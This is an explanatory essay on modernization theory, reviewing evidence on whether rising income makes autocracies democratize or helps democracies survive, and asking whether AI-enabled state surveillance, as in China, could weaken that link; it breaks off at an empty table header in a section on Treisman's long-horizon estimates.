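# Will AI-enabled surveillance break the link between prosperity and liberalization?

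## What the link between prosperity and liberalization is

Modernization theory is the claim that economic development makes a country more likely to become and remain democratic. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave it its best-known form in 1959, and social scientists have argued about it ever since. Democracy has clearly been more common in richer countries. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes 2003) reproduces a count of regimes between 1950 and 1990, with one observation per country per year. Democracies made up 16 percent of the observations where income per head was below $2,000 and 95 percent where it was above $7,000.

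Only three groups of countries have ever had incomes above about $25,000 a head, according to Treisman's *Economic Development and Democracy* (2019): developed democracies, a handful of dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. China may become another kind of exception to the link between wealth and democracy. Its national income per head reached $14,230 in 2025, $145 short of the World Bank's high-income threshold, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. (That threshold and Treisman's $25,000 are in different kinds of dollars, a problem throughout this subject.) Chinese police also use AI systems to watch the population and pick out suspects, tools that no earlier autocracy had while it was growing rich. It is unclear whether a country with such tools will still democratize as it grows rich, the way others usually have.

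### Becoming democratic and staying democratic

Wealth and democracy could go together for two reasons that people often confuse. Autocracies might be more likely to become democracies as they grow richer. Or democracies might appear at any level of income, for many reasons, but survive mainly in rich countries. Scholars have interpreted Lipset both ways.

The entry rate is the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy, and the breakdown rate is the yearly chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy. If two of 100 autocracies become democracies in a given year, the entry rate is 2 percent. If the rate stays at 2 percent, an autocracy's expected lifetime is 50 years, which is one divided by the rate. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) called the claim that wealth affects entry "endogenous", because development itself produces the democracy, and the claim that wealth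 affects survival "exogenous", because the democracy arises for other reasons and wealth only helps it survive.

They also set out the arithmetic that connects the two rates to what an observer sees on a map. If both rates stay constant, the share of countries that are democracies settles at

entry rate ÷ (entry rate + breakdown rate).

Wealth could make democracy more common by helping autocracies democratize or by keeping democracies from breaking down, and a snapshot of the world's rich countries can look the same either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in poor countries 2 percent of autocracies become democracies each year and 2 percent of democracies break down, so that half of poor countries end up as democracies. If wealth raises the first rate to 8 percent and leaves the second alone, the share of democracies among rich countries settles at 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. If wealth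 instead cuts the breakdown rate to 0.5 percent and leaves the first rate alone, the share settles at 2 ÷ 2.5, which is also 80 percent. The difference is large for someone living in a rich autocracy, because the regime can expect to last about 12 years in the first case and 50 years, as long as a poor autocracy, in the second.

The speed of change differs too. With rates of 8 and 2 percent, the share moves halfway from its present level to its final one in under seven years. With rates of 2 and 0.5 percent, this takes about 27 years. So a world that is becoming mostly democratic could still contain many old, rich autocracies.

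Surveillance could affect either rate. If wealth does put pressure on autocrats, and surveillance lets them resist it, the entry rate among rich autocracies might fall from 8 percent a year back to 2, and the share of democracies among rich countries would gradually decline from 80 percent to 50. If wealth puts no special pressure on autocrats, surveillance could still help them survive the wars, successions and economic crises that bring down regimes at every income level. If the entry rate fell from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected life of an autocracy would rise from 50 years to 200.

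The breakdown rate is easier to overlook because discussions of AI and autocracy tend to focus on China. But an elected government that can read its opponents' messages and track their movements has new ways to make sure it never loses an election. If that raised the breakdown rate in rich democracies from 0.5 to 2 percent while the entry rate stayed at 2 percent, the result would again be a rich world split evenly between democracies and autocracies.

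### Liberalizing without democratizing

An autocracy is a regime whose rulers cannot be removed through competitive elections. This includes military juntas, monarchies and one-party states, as well as countries whose governments hold regular elections but make sure they win them. Democratization is the change from autocracy to a regime with competitive elections. Liberalization is a looser term for an expansion of civil and political freedoms, such as the freedom to publish, organize or travel. It may stop well short of elections that the rulers could lose.

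In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Taiwan was much freer than it had been but still an autocracy. Its government ended nearly four decades of martial law in 1987 and soon allowed opposition parties and new newspapers. But Taiwanese voters did not choose a president in a contested election until the mid-1990s, and Przeworski and Limongi still list Taiwan as a dictatorship in 1990. Although elections followed the new freedoms in Taiwan, liberalization does not by definition have to lead to democracy, and rulers can also take freedoms back.

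Most of the research counts democratizations, so many datasets would record no change in an autocracy that relaxed censorship for ten years but kept the same people in power.

### Measuring democracy

Researchers measure democracy either with a yes-or-no coding or with a scale. Przeworski and Limongi use a yes-or-no coding, on the ground that some regimes are more democratic than others but that none is democratic unless its offices are contested. They call a regime a dictatorship if any one of four conditions holds:

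- The chief executive is not elected.
- The legislature is not elected.
- There is no more than one party.
- The incumbents have held office for more than two terms, or without election, and have never lost an election.

The last condition is the debatable one. It will sometimes misclassify a real democracy whose voters like the governing party, but Przeworski and Limongi accept that risk to catch regimes whose elections are for show. Under their rules, Singapore, Malaysia and Mexico all counted as dictatorships in the 1980s, although each held multiparty elections.

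The best-known scale comes from Polity, a long-running American project that grades how states choose their executives, how constrained those executives are, and how open political competition is. Scores run from -10 (a hereditary monarchy) to +10 (a consolidated democracy), according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project*. The project classifies countries from -10 to -6 as autocracies, those from +6 to +10 as democracies, and those in between as "anocracies", meaning mixed or incoherent regimes.

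Most statistical studies use the Polity2 version of the score, which is a country's points for democracy minus its points for autocracy, adjusted so that researchers can follow the country through chaotic years. One adjustment affects the dating of transitions. When a country spends several years in transition, with no settled institutions to grade, Polity2 fills the gap with evenly spaced steps. The QoG Institute's *Revised Combined Polity Score* gives the example of an imaginary country that scores -7 in 1957, spends three years in transition and reaches +5 in 1961. Polity2 assigns it -4, -1 and +2 for the years between. The country has gained twelve points in four years but is still one point short of the democratic band, so it has liberalized without democratizing.

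Treisman uses five thresholds for democracy because the choice of threshold can change which countries count as having democratized. One is a Polity2 score of 6 or more. Three require competitive elections but differ on how many men must have the vote. The strictest requires a country to be a "liberal democracy" as classified by V-Dem, a project that relies mainly on country experts.

Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares seven leading measures and finds that they agree about large differences, such as the one between Norway and North Korea. The choice of measure matters more for countries that are near a dividing line or in the middle of a change, and the United States is now one of them. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) records that the country has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. The Center for Systemic Peace,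 which produces the Polity scores, goes further. It scored the United States at 0 from January 2025 and no longer considers it a democracy. The number of breakdowns among rich democracies therefore depends on which measure is used.

Polity's public dataset ends in 2018, which further limits its use for studying AI. The Center held up later releases after the US government stopped funding the work in February 2020. V-Dem still updates its data, and counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

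### Measuring income

The usual measure of development is income per head, a country's total output or income divided by its population. It is an imperfect proxy for schooling, factories, city life and other things that tend to come together, since a country can also become rich by pumping oil.

Income per head is also an estimate. When Jordan's statisticians updated their methods, they found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. Togo's income per head jumped after a census cut the population estimate by 11.7 percent. Both countries moved up a category in the World Bank's 2026 income classification (World Bank, *Who moves up and why*, 2026).

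Two choices about the dollar figures make a much bigger difference. One is how to convert a national currency into dollars. Market exchange rates understate living standards in poorer countries, where a haircut or a month's rent costs less, so economists often use purchasing-power parity (PPP), which adjusts for local prices. StatisticsTimes' *China GDP per capita* (2026) gives International Monetary Fund projections for China in 2025 of $13,806 at market rates and $29,191 at PPP.

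The other choice is which year's prices to use. Przeworski and Limongi use 1985 dollars, Treisman uses 2011 dollars, and a current World Bank series uses 2021 dollars. A dollar bought more in 1985 than in 2011, so the same standard of living is a lower dollar figure in Przeworski and Limongi than in Treisman.

Przeworski and Limongi count a democracy as wealthy if its income per head is above $6,055 in 1985 PPP dollars, which was Argentina's level in 1975. US consumer prices slightly more than doubled between 1985 and 2011 and had roughly tripled by 2025, so the same threshold is about $12,700 in the 2011 dollars Treisman uses and about $18,000 in 2025 dollars. Treisman puts China's income per head in 2016 somewhere under $15,000. That upper bound is nearly two and a half times the unadjusted $6,055, but less than a fifth above the threshold in 2011 dollars.

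China has not yet reached the income level above which Treisman finds only democracies, oil states and Singapore. That level is $25,000 per person in 2011 dollars, or roughly $36,000 in 2025 prices, and China is at $29,191. Comparing China's figure with the unadjusted $25,000 would wrongly suggest that it has already passed the threshold.

These conversions are rough. PPP estimates change with each new survey of world prices, and by different amounts for different countries, so no single multiplier is exactly right. The choice of price index also matters. The World Bank's high-income line began at $6,000 in 1987 prices, according to doc.surf's *World Bank high-income economy*, and the Bank has since raised it only for inflation, averaged across several large economies. The line for 2025 was $14,375, or 2.4 times the original, while US consumer prices rose by a factor of about 2.8 over the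 same years. A threshold converted from an old study is accurate to within perhaps a fifth, so it can't support an argument that depends on more precision.

### How autocrats keep control

Three terms recur in the literature on autocracy. Co-optation is using benefits such as welfare, jobs or public services to win people's support, or at least keep them quiet. Targeted repression is punishing or stopping selected individuals rather than whole groups or crowds, as when police detain a strike's organizer the night before and leave the other workers alone. Preference falsification is hiding one's real political views because stating them is dangerous. When many people do this, neither the ruler nor the citizens can tell how much support the regime really has.

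Digital surveillance is the collecting and linking of data on people through cameras, phones, identity systems and online platforms. It becomes AI-enabled when software identifies people, flags risks or predicts behaviour. A camera that records a street is digital surveillance, and it becomes AI-enabled if software compares the recorded faces with a police list and alerts an officer. AI mainly lowers the cost of surveillance, because a state no longer needs a person to watch each screen or read each file. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI-enabled systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system in China. The others are from the Netherlands, Israel and Russia.

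## Why growing richer was expected to bring democracy

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), Lipset traced the link between wealth and democracy back to Aristotle. He complained that political philosophers argued from single cases, so anyone could dismiss a proposed condition for democracy by naming one country that broke the rule. He wanted to compare as many countries as he could, without treating exceptions as disproof.

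### Lipset's comparison

Lipset sorted 48 countries into four groups. A European or English-speaking country counted as a stable democracy if it had been continuously democratic since the First World War and no fascist or communist movement had won 20 percent of the vote in the past 25 years. Thirteen countries passed, including Britain, Sweden and the United States. France, Italy and Finland failed, which put them in the same group as Spain and Bulgaria. For Latin America he required only more or less free elections during most of the same period. Seven countries qualified, including Mexico, although Lipset knew that its governing party counted the votes and did not let the opposition win.

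He then averaged 15 indicators for each group, mostly from United Nations figures for the years around 1950. They covered wealth, industry, education and city life. These are five of them:

| Average for the group | Europe and English-speaking: stable democracies | Europe: unstable democracies and dictatorships | Latin America: democracies and unstable dictatorships | Latin America: stable dictatorships |
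|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $695 | $308 | $171 | $119 |
| People per motor vehicle | 17 | 143 | 99 | 274 |
| Employed men working in agriculture | 21% | 41% | 52% | 67% |
| People living in towns of over 20,000 | 43% | 24% | 28% | 17% |
| Literacy | 96% | 85% | 74% | 46% |

In each region, the more democratic group of countries was ahead of the less democratic group on all 15 indicators. But the connection was loose. The more democratic Latin American countries were poorer on average than the European dictatorships. Incomes also overlapped within regions. The stable European democracies ranged from $420 to $1,453 per person, and the less democratic European countries from $128 to $482.

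Lipset meant his claim as a probability. The richer a nation, he wrote, "the greater the chances that it will sustain democracy". He compared this to voting in the United States and England, where poorer people were more likely to vote Democratic or Labor. The pattern held even though many poor people voted for the conservative party.

Lipset also expected exceptions, because a country's history can work against its economy. Germany had industry, wealth and good schools, but a series of historical events had left important groups unwilling to accept its democracy as legitimate. He argued that political outcomes can reinforce themselves, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's image of dice that become more heavily loaded toward a number each time it comes up. A poor country that sustains a democracy, for example, may build the schools and private associations that help the democracy last.

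A comparison of countries at one moment can't show that wealth caused some to be more democratic than others. Lipset's best-known sentence is about sustaining democracy, but Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) point out in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that he also thought wealth helped to create it. They dispute both claims. Much of the case for modernization theory therefore depends on explaining how growth would lead to democracy. Haggard and Kaufman (2016) note in *Democratization During the Third Wave* that researchers have put less effort into studying these mechanisms than into testing the correlation.

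### Moderate citizens

Lipset himself argued mainly that prosperity makes politics more moderate. Workers with higher and more secure incomes can think years ahead, so they come to prefer gradual reform to revolution. The middle class grows, and it favors moderate parties over extreme ones. Richer societies also have more clubs, unions and other associations that the state doesn't run. These groups spread opposition ideas and teach people how politics works.

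Lipset admitted that the evidence on associations was thin. Surveys in five countries found that 40 to 50 percent of adults in each belonged to an association, and membership was no lower in France and Germany, whose democracies were less stable, than in the United States, Britain and Sweden.

Lipset quoted Tocqueville's remark that only people with nothing to lose revolt. If so, prosperity should also make a dictator's subjects less likely to rise up. The moderation that comes with prosperity is a good reason to expect a rich democracy to survive, but it doesn't explain why a rich autocracy would fall. To explain that, later writers needed mechanisms that put pressure on the ruler.

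### Workers and the middle class

A peasant who depends on one landlord and rarely meets farmers from the next valley has little chance of organizing anything. Treisman describes how industry changes this by drawing peasants into cities, where they live and work together, away from the landlord and the village priest. They find out that others share their grievances, form unions and learn to strike. A government that needs them as workers or soldiers may then offer them political rights.

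But strikers often want better pay and have no interest in changing the regime. A worker can also end up as dependent on an employer as he once was on a landlord. And early industrialization can suit a dictator, because most of the growth comes from moving people and capital into factories, which Stalin did by force.

Industry also creates a class of owners, managers, lawyers and engineers. They have property a ruler could seize and careers an official could ruin, so they want courts, predictable laws and some influence over lawmakers. On this account, representative government came about when a rising business class defeated the landed aristocracy.

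This class may not want democracy for everyone, though. Highly literate people in nineteenth-century Europe often strongly opposed giving the vote to people who could not read. A ruler might satisfy worried property owners with better commercial courts, a limited liberalization that would not move the country toward competitive elections.

### Wealth that can move

The next mechanism, which Treisman credits to a 1985 paper by Bates and Lien, works through taxes. A ruler can double the tax on a rice field because the field can't be moved. A factory is nearly as easy to tax, since its owner has already sunk money into it. But a software firm consists mostly of ideas and skilled people, which can move, and international banking lets its owners keep their savings abroad. As an economy shifts from farms to factories to information, the ruler finds it harder to take wealth by force and has to offer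 something in return, such as a say in how he spends the money.

This bargain includes only people with something worth taxing, so it could produce an assembly of large taxpayers and leave everyone else without a vote. It also depends on the ruler needing tax revenue, and a government with enormous oil income may not need it.

### Schools

Industry needs workers who can read instructions, so industrialists come to support public schooling. In Britain, the share of 10-year-olds enrolled in school rose from 40 to 100 percent between 1870 and 1900. Treisman lists several ways that schooling then makes people harder to rule without their consent. They learn to write, negotiate and run an organization, and they become more confident that they can influence politics. Enough of them can read to support newspapers, which spread criticism and help people coordinate. Universities bring together large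 numbers of students, who are often the first to protest.

Murtin and Wacziarg (2011), in *The Democratic Transition*, tried to measure the effect of schooling on democracy. They followed about 70 countries from 1870 to 2000 and rescaled the Polity score to run from 0 (full autocracy) to 1 (full democracy). In their preferred estimate, each additional year of primary schooling among adults was associated with a score 0.074 higher a decade later, controlling for the country's earlier score and permanent characteristics. Average primary schooling rose by 2.3 years over the period, which implies a gain of 0.17. Democracy scores rose by 0.36, so primary schooling accounts for about 47 percent of the increase. For 1960 to 2000, the figure is 54 percent.

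That calculation holds only if the 0.074 is a causal effect. Murtin and Wacziarg tested whether democracy affects schooling and found little evidence that it does. Their estimate of schooling's effect on democracy depends somewhat on the method. It was positive and statistically significant in 24 of the 36 versions of the test they ran, which varied the method, the period and the set of countries.

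Secondary and higher education mattered much less for democracy once primary schooling was taken into account. This fits poorly with the idea that students bring down dictators, and suggests that most of education's political effect comes when a population learns to read. An autocracy that already sends every child to primary school may have little to fear from building universities.

Schools can also teach obedience. In 1916 the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that German schools aimed at "thoroughgoing subordination" to existing institutions. Lipset cited him as a reason not to assume that the Soviet Union's new schools would make the country democratic.

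In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues tested this in China, where the government introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010 with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and only for students entering high school, so a student could use the old books while someone a year younger in the same province used the new ones. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the old books with those who had used the new ones.

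Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, rated China as more democratic and were more skeptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, which summarizes an earlier draft, estimates that the books persuaded about 20 percent of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred views. The effect on beliefs about Chinese democracy was two and a half times that of having parents in the Communist Party.

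The books did not make students keener on environmental protection, which the government had wanted to promote, and if anything made them less so. Cantoni and colleagues also found no significant change in political activity, though undergraduates in Beijing had few opportunities for it.

The study is good evidence against the assumption that schooling spreads democratic values whatever the textbooks contain. It is weaker evidence against the argument that schooling teaches political skills. A student who has learned to trust officials has still learned to write, argue and organize, and could use those skills against the government if that trust disappeared.

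### Knowledge work

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel split modernization into two phases. Industrialization makes people less religious and more used to bureaucracy, and it can lead to fascism or communism as easily as to democracy. Pressure for democracy comes later, when most people work in services and many handle information.

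This kind of economy leads people to demand freedom in two ways. People who grew up taking food and safety for granted start to care more about other things, such as choosing how to live. And work that requires judgment, unlike work on an assembly line, gets people used to thinking for themselves. Inglehart and Welzel call the resulting emphasis on free choice, tolerance and participation "self-expression values." People who hold these values want civil and political liberties, and are more willing to sign petitions and join demonstrations to get them.

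*Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) adds that a knowledge economy can't function well without educated people who think independently, so a regime that represses them damages its own economy. This puts pressure on a ruler even if nobody protests.

Inglehart and Welzel's evidence comes from surveys in more than 80 societies. Self-expression values were more closely linked to democracy than income was, and the apparent effect of income shrank sharply once they took these values into account. The main objection is that democracy may produce the values, because people who have lived for decades with free elections and a free press may have learned to like them. Inglehart and Welzel argue that the influence runs mostly from values to institutions, but many researchers dispute this. People in autocracies may also hide their real views in surveys, although questions about tolerance or trust are presumably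 safer to answer honestly than questions about the ruler.

They also do not think the process is automatic or permanent. Rich countries with different religious and political histories still have different values, and economic collapse can reverse the trend, as it did in Germany during the Great Depression.

### Richer elites

Lipset also thought that wealth made the upper class more willing to share power. He argued that the rich in a poor country fear a poor majority will vote to take what they have, while in a rich country some redistribution makes little difference to them. A later version of the argument adds that elites worry less when their wealth is in forms that a new government can't easily seize.

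This is the weakest of the mechanisms. Treisman objects that a poor majority with the power to take some of the elite's wealth could take all of it, so it isn't clear why the rich would worry less. Revolutions or groups of generals also forced many autocrats from office, and the attitudes of the wealthy had little to do with it.

The argument also assumes that democracy increases redistribution, which it often hasn't done. Treisman cites research showing that autocracies have seized and reallocated land more often than democracies, and that democracy alone did not lead Western countries to tax the rich more heavily. Haggard and Kaufman report that studies of inequality and democratization have mixed results. Several, including their own, find no significant relationship.

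### South Korea in 1987

South Korea is a standard example because many of these changes happened there within one generation. More than 60 percent of its workers were in farming in the early 1960s. By 1987 a little over 20 percent were, close to the average for the stable democracies in Lipset's table. Military men ruled for most of that time.

Autocracies have fallen at quite different levels of income. South Korea's income per head in 1987 was about $3,500 at market exchange rates, or very roughly $10,000 in the 2011 PPP dollars that Treisman uses. In those dollars, Treisman puts Indonesia above $6,000 by the end of Suharto's rule in 1998, and Argentina near $13,000 when it returned to democracy in 1983.

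In 1980 the South Korean army crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju, and General Chun Doo-hwan took over the presidency. In 1987, with his term about to end, Chun chose another former general, Roh Tae-woo, as his successor, and an electoral college that favored the regime was supposed to confirm the choice. Students who were already protesting the death of a student under police torture filled the streets that June, and this time office workers joined them. On June 29 Roh accepted direct presidential elections. He won the vote that December, after the two main opposition candidates split the vote against him.

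The events fit some of the mechanisms better than others. Students and office workers made up much of the crowd, which fits the arguments about education and the middle class. Most of the big strikes came later that summer, after Roh had given way, and the strikers mainly wanted better pay and independent unions. Mobile wealth doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the largest business groups relied on state-controlled credit.

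The end of Chun's term, rather than growth, explains why the change came in 1987. Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year, which made another massacre riskier for Chun, and the US government warned against using troops. South Korea was also much richer in 1987 than in 1980, but one case isn't enough to tell how much that contributed.

### The pressures on an autocracy

From the ruler's side, the mechanisms amount to seven pressures:

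1. Workers who live and work close together can strike and protest.
2. Property owners and professionals want laws that bind officials.
3. Owners of mobile wealth can put it out of reach, so the ruler has to bargain for revenue.
4. Educated people know how to organize, and they read and spread information that the ruler would like to suppress.
5. People who grew up in security and use their own judgment at work come to want more freedom in politics.
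6. The economy depends on skilled people who think independently, so repressing them slows growth.
7. Wealthy elites have less to lose from democracy and so less reason to defend the regime, although the evidence for this is weak.

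## Does wealth create democracies or only preserve them?

If prosperity puts these pressures on autocrats, rich autocracies should become democracies more often than poor ones. Przeworski and Limongi tested this in 1997 and concluded that they don't. Researchers have argued about that conclusion ever since. The dispute matters here because AI surveillance can only break a link between prosperity and liberalization if that link exists.

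### Counting regimes from 1950 to 1990

Przeworski and Limongi followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, leaving out six that earned at least half of their income from oil. These countries had 224 regimes, 123 dictatorships and 101 democracies. For each year, the researchers recorded each country's type of regime, its income the year before, and whether the regime survived. From these records they calculated an entry rate and a breakdown rate at each level of income.

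| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Entry rate | Breakdown rate | Long-run share of democracies | Long-run share if the entry rate were 2.06% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 30% | 27% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 42% | 35% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 33% | 38% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 72% | 52% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 88% | 70% |
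| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 88% | 71% |
| Above 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Democracies broke down less often at each higher income level. A democracy in the poorest group could expect to last eight years. No democracy fell in a country with a per capita income above Argentina's in 1975, which was $6,055 (about $18,000 in 2025 dollars), even though 32 democracies spent a total of 736 years above that line, including 252 years of economic crisis. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

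The entry rate is less regular, rising until about $6,000 and then dropping. Przeworski and Limongi thought a useful version of modernization theory should name an income at which a dictatorship is fairly sure to fall, and they couldn't find one. Spain was still a dictatorship at $7,390, East Germany at $10,433 and Singapore at $11,698. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships had grown over a long period and reached $4,115, the income at which democracy is as likely as dictatorship in their model. Some of those 19 fell at about that income, some fell many years later and some never did.

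They also warned against crediting growth with every transition that follows a boom. Taiwan had an income per person of $968 in 1961 and held its first contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. If its dictatorship had faced a 2 percent risk of ending each year for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had only about an even chance of lasting until 1995.

The last column of the table shows why rich countries end up democratic even if wealth never brings down a dictator. The calculation assumes that autocracies end by chance at the same rate everywhere, 2.06 percent a year, which was the average for the whole sample. The long-run share of democracies still rises from 14 percent in the poorest countries to 100 percent in the richest. Wars, deaths and crises end dictatorships at every income level, but the democracies that follow soon collapse in poor countries and last in rich ones,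 so rich democracies accumulate over the decades.

At the actual rates for countries above $5,000 (5.7 percent for entry into democracy and 0.23 percent for breakdown), democracies would eventually make up 96.1 percent of the group. Przeworski and Limongi pointed out that even if wealth multiplied the entry rate several times, it could raise this eventual share by only the remaining 3.9 points. But the entry rate also determines how long people in rich autocracies wait for democracy.

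### Too few rich dictatorships to count

But the entry rates in the table do vary with income. Autocracies with incomes between $4,000 and $7,000 became democracies at a rate of 5.6 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent for poorer ones. The case against an effect of wealth depends heavily on the last row, where the rate drops to 3.3 percent. That figure comes from one transition in 30 years of observations. If the true rate had been 6 percent, there would have been a 46 percent chance of seeing one transition or none.

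Boix and Stokes objected in 2003 that there are too few rich dictatorships to estimate reliably how often they become democracies. They imagined that in 2050 only one dictatorship is left, with an income of $10,000. The estimated rate of democratization at that income would be 100 percent if it became a democracy and zero if it did not. They argued that rich dictatorships are scarce because growth at lower incomes has already turned most of them into democracies. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies, so a study that begins in 1950 misses how they became democratic.

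Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850. In their model, the yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy before 1925 rose from under 5 percent at an income of $1,000 to over 20 percent at $3,500. After 1945, it was about 2 percent at $1,000 and 4 percent at $12,000, a difference that is not statistically significant. Przeworski himself, with Alvarez, Cheibub and Limongi, had found a small but significant effect of income on transitions to democracy in *Democracy and Development* (2000), which controlled for religion, colonial history and other factors. Boix and Stokes note that the four seemed reluctant to embrace this finding.

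Leaving out oil producers and countries under Soviet control makes the postwar effect much larger. In that version, the yearly chance of a transition rises from 6 percent at the lowest incomes to 33 percent at $12,000. The 33 percent figure deserves little weight because, among the remaining countries, Singapore was the only dictatorship anywhere near that income, and it did not democratize.

Boix and Stokes also challenged the theory. Przeworski and Limongi had suggested that rich democracies survive because an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have many, so seizing power to grab all of the country's income is less tempting. Boix and Stokes formalized this argument and found that it applies to dictators too, because they also have less to gain from keeping power when the country is rich. If this explains why wealth preserves democracies, then wealth should also create some.

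### Comparing each country with itself

A more radical objection is that wealth may neither create democracies nor preserve them. In *Income and Democracy* (2004, final version 2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues compared the United States with Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but something in the two countries' histories could have caused both differences. They thought it was better to ask whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer.

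Researchers study this question with country fixed effects, which give every country its own baseline. A made-up example with two countries, scored for democracy on a scale from 0 to 1, shows how this works.

| | Income, 1970 | Democracy, 1970 | Income, 1995 | Democracy, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $10,000 | 0.9 | $20,000 | 0.9 |
| Country B | $1,000 | 0.3 | $4,000 | 0.3 |

Suppose that in 1970 country A is ten times as rich as country B and scores 0.6 higher on democracy. A simple comparison suggests that wealth brings democracy. Fixed effects subtract each country's own average, which is 0.9 for A's score and 0.3 for B's, leaving only the changes over time. B's income grows faster than A's, but the gap between their scores does not narrow, so the estimated effect of income is zero. If B's score had risen to 0.5, the estimate would have been positive.

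The method removes anything about a country that doesn't change, such as its geography or colonial past, without anyone having to measure it. But it also discards most of the differences between countries. If wealth takes a century to affect democracy, the method will discard most of its effect too.

Acemoglu and colleagues applied this to 150 countries, observed every five years between 1960 and 2000, and also removed worldwide trends. Without fixed effects, a doubling of a country's income was associated with a democracy score about 0.05 higher five years later. With fixed effects, the difference was 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. Using Polity scores instead of Freedom House's index of political rights made no difference.

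They read this as strong evidence against a causal effect, but the estimate is too imprecise for that. The range within two standard errors runs from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.055 per doubling, which just includes the original 0.05.

"Income and Democracy" also examined changes in income that politics was unlikely to have caused, using a country's savings rate several years earlier and growth among its trading partners. Neither method showed a positive effect of income on democracy. A longer dataset that began in 1875 didn't either, though it covered only 25 countries.

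*Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* applied the same approach separately to transitions to democracy and democratic breakdowns. Acemoglu and colleagues found that an autocracy was no more likely to democratize when it was richer than usual for that country, and a democracy was no more likely to fall when it was poorer than usual. The second finding contradicts Przeworski and Limongi's claim that wealth preserves democracies, which almost everyone else accepts.

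### Institutions from 500 years ago

If income has no effect on democracy, something else must explain why rich countries are democratic today. Acemoglu and colleagues start from 1500, when no country was a democracy and incomes differed much less than they do now. The countries that have grown most since then have also become the most democratic. The researchers think this is because certain events, which they call critical junctures, set countries on different paths, some toward both prosperity and democracy and others toward neither.

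Their main example is colonization. In the northeastern United States, settlers moved onto relatively empty land and became small farmers. Because their holdings were similar, they could run representative institutions, which let newcomers start businesses without much resistance from an established elite. In Peru and Bolivia, large estates relied on the forced labor of indigenous people, and the landowners had no reason to want either democracy or industry.

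"Income and Democracy" tests this on former European colonies. Between 1500 and 2000, a larger rise in income went with a larger rise in democracy, with a coefficient of 0.136. The paper then controls for the date of independence, how far the first independent governments limited the ruler's power, and population density in 1500, since Europeans extracted more wealth where there were more people to exploit. With these controls, the coefficient falls to 0.025, which is indistinguishable from zero.

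For the whole world, with a control for religion but not for population density, the estimated link between income and democracy fell from 0.134 to 0.047. The researchers calculated that at that rate, an average dictatorship in the year 1500 would need an income of $984 billion per person to become a democracy.

One of these controls, limits on the ruler, is itself part of the democracy score, so the test partly uses early democracy to explain later democracy. Treisman adds that history explains less than the theory suggests. The origin of a country's legal system and its colonial history together account for less than a fifth of the variation in regimes today. Panama and Indonesia, where colonial institutions should have been among the worst, have both been democracies for decades.

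### Great powers

In *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, Boix (2011) thought that the long test by Acemoglu and colleagues covered too few countries, only 25. He kept the fixed effects but used all sovereign states between 1820 and 2000. In his ten-year data, a 10 percent rise in income raised the democracy score by about 0.02 in the long run. Rich countries have become more than ten times richer over the past two centuries, and a tenfold rise in income would raise the score by a little under half of the scale.

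Boix also tested whether income or democracy came first. Past income helped to predict democracy even after he controlled for a country's past democracy scores, but past democracy did not help to predict income. Limits on the ruler's power did predict income, so he accepts part of the argument about institutions. In his account, early institutions made some countries rich, and wealth then made them democratic.

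His explanation for the weak postwar results is that great powers interfere in the politics of smaller countries. An authoritarian power protects friendly dictators. A democratic power would rather have democratic allies, but may support a dictator if it fears that the alternative is a revolution that helps its rival. Boix sorted the years since 1800 by the great powers of the time, and estimated how strongly income raised the chance of becoming a democracy in each kind of period:

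- **Democratic great powers only (1918–1932 and 1991–2000):** 0.096.
- **Rival blocs of democracies and autocracies (1933–1990):** 0.043.
- **Alliances that ignored ideology (1849–1917):** 0.039.
- **Domination by conservative monarchies (before 1849):** about zero.

Income protected existing democracies nearly as well when the great powers were split into rival blocs as when they were all democracies. A study limited to 1950–1990 would therefore find that wealth preserves democracies but does little to create them, as Przeworski and Limongi did.

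One of his examples is South Korea. In the crisis of 1979–80, the US government feared a repeat of the Iranian revolution and accepted continued dictatorship. It pushed for democracy in 1987, after South Korea's rising income had made a stable democracy more likely and a revolution less likely.

Boix defined the categories himself, and they cover only a few periods, so other things that changed at the same time could explain the differences. If the rivalry between the United States and China divides the world into opposing blocs again, his estimates imply that wealth would do less to create democracies even without AI-enabled surveillance. It would then be easy to blame surveillance for an effect of great-power politics.

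### Looking over twenty years instead of one

Treisman argues that income works too slowly to show up in data that cover a year or two at a time. Using data going back to 1820, he estimated how much a tenfold difference in income adds to the chance that an autocracy will be a democracy one, five, ten or twenty years later. He included fixed effects for countries and years.

| Definition of democracy | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
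|---|---|---|---|---|
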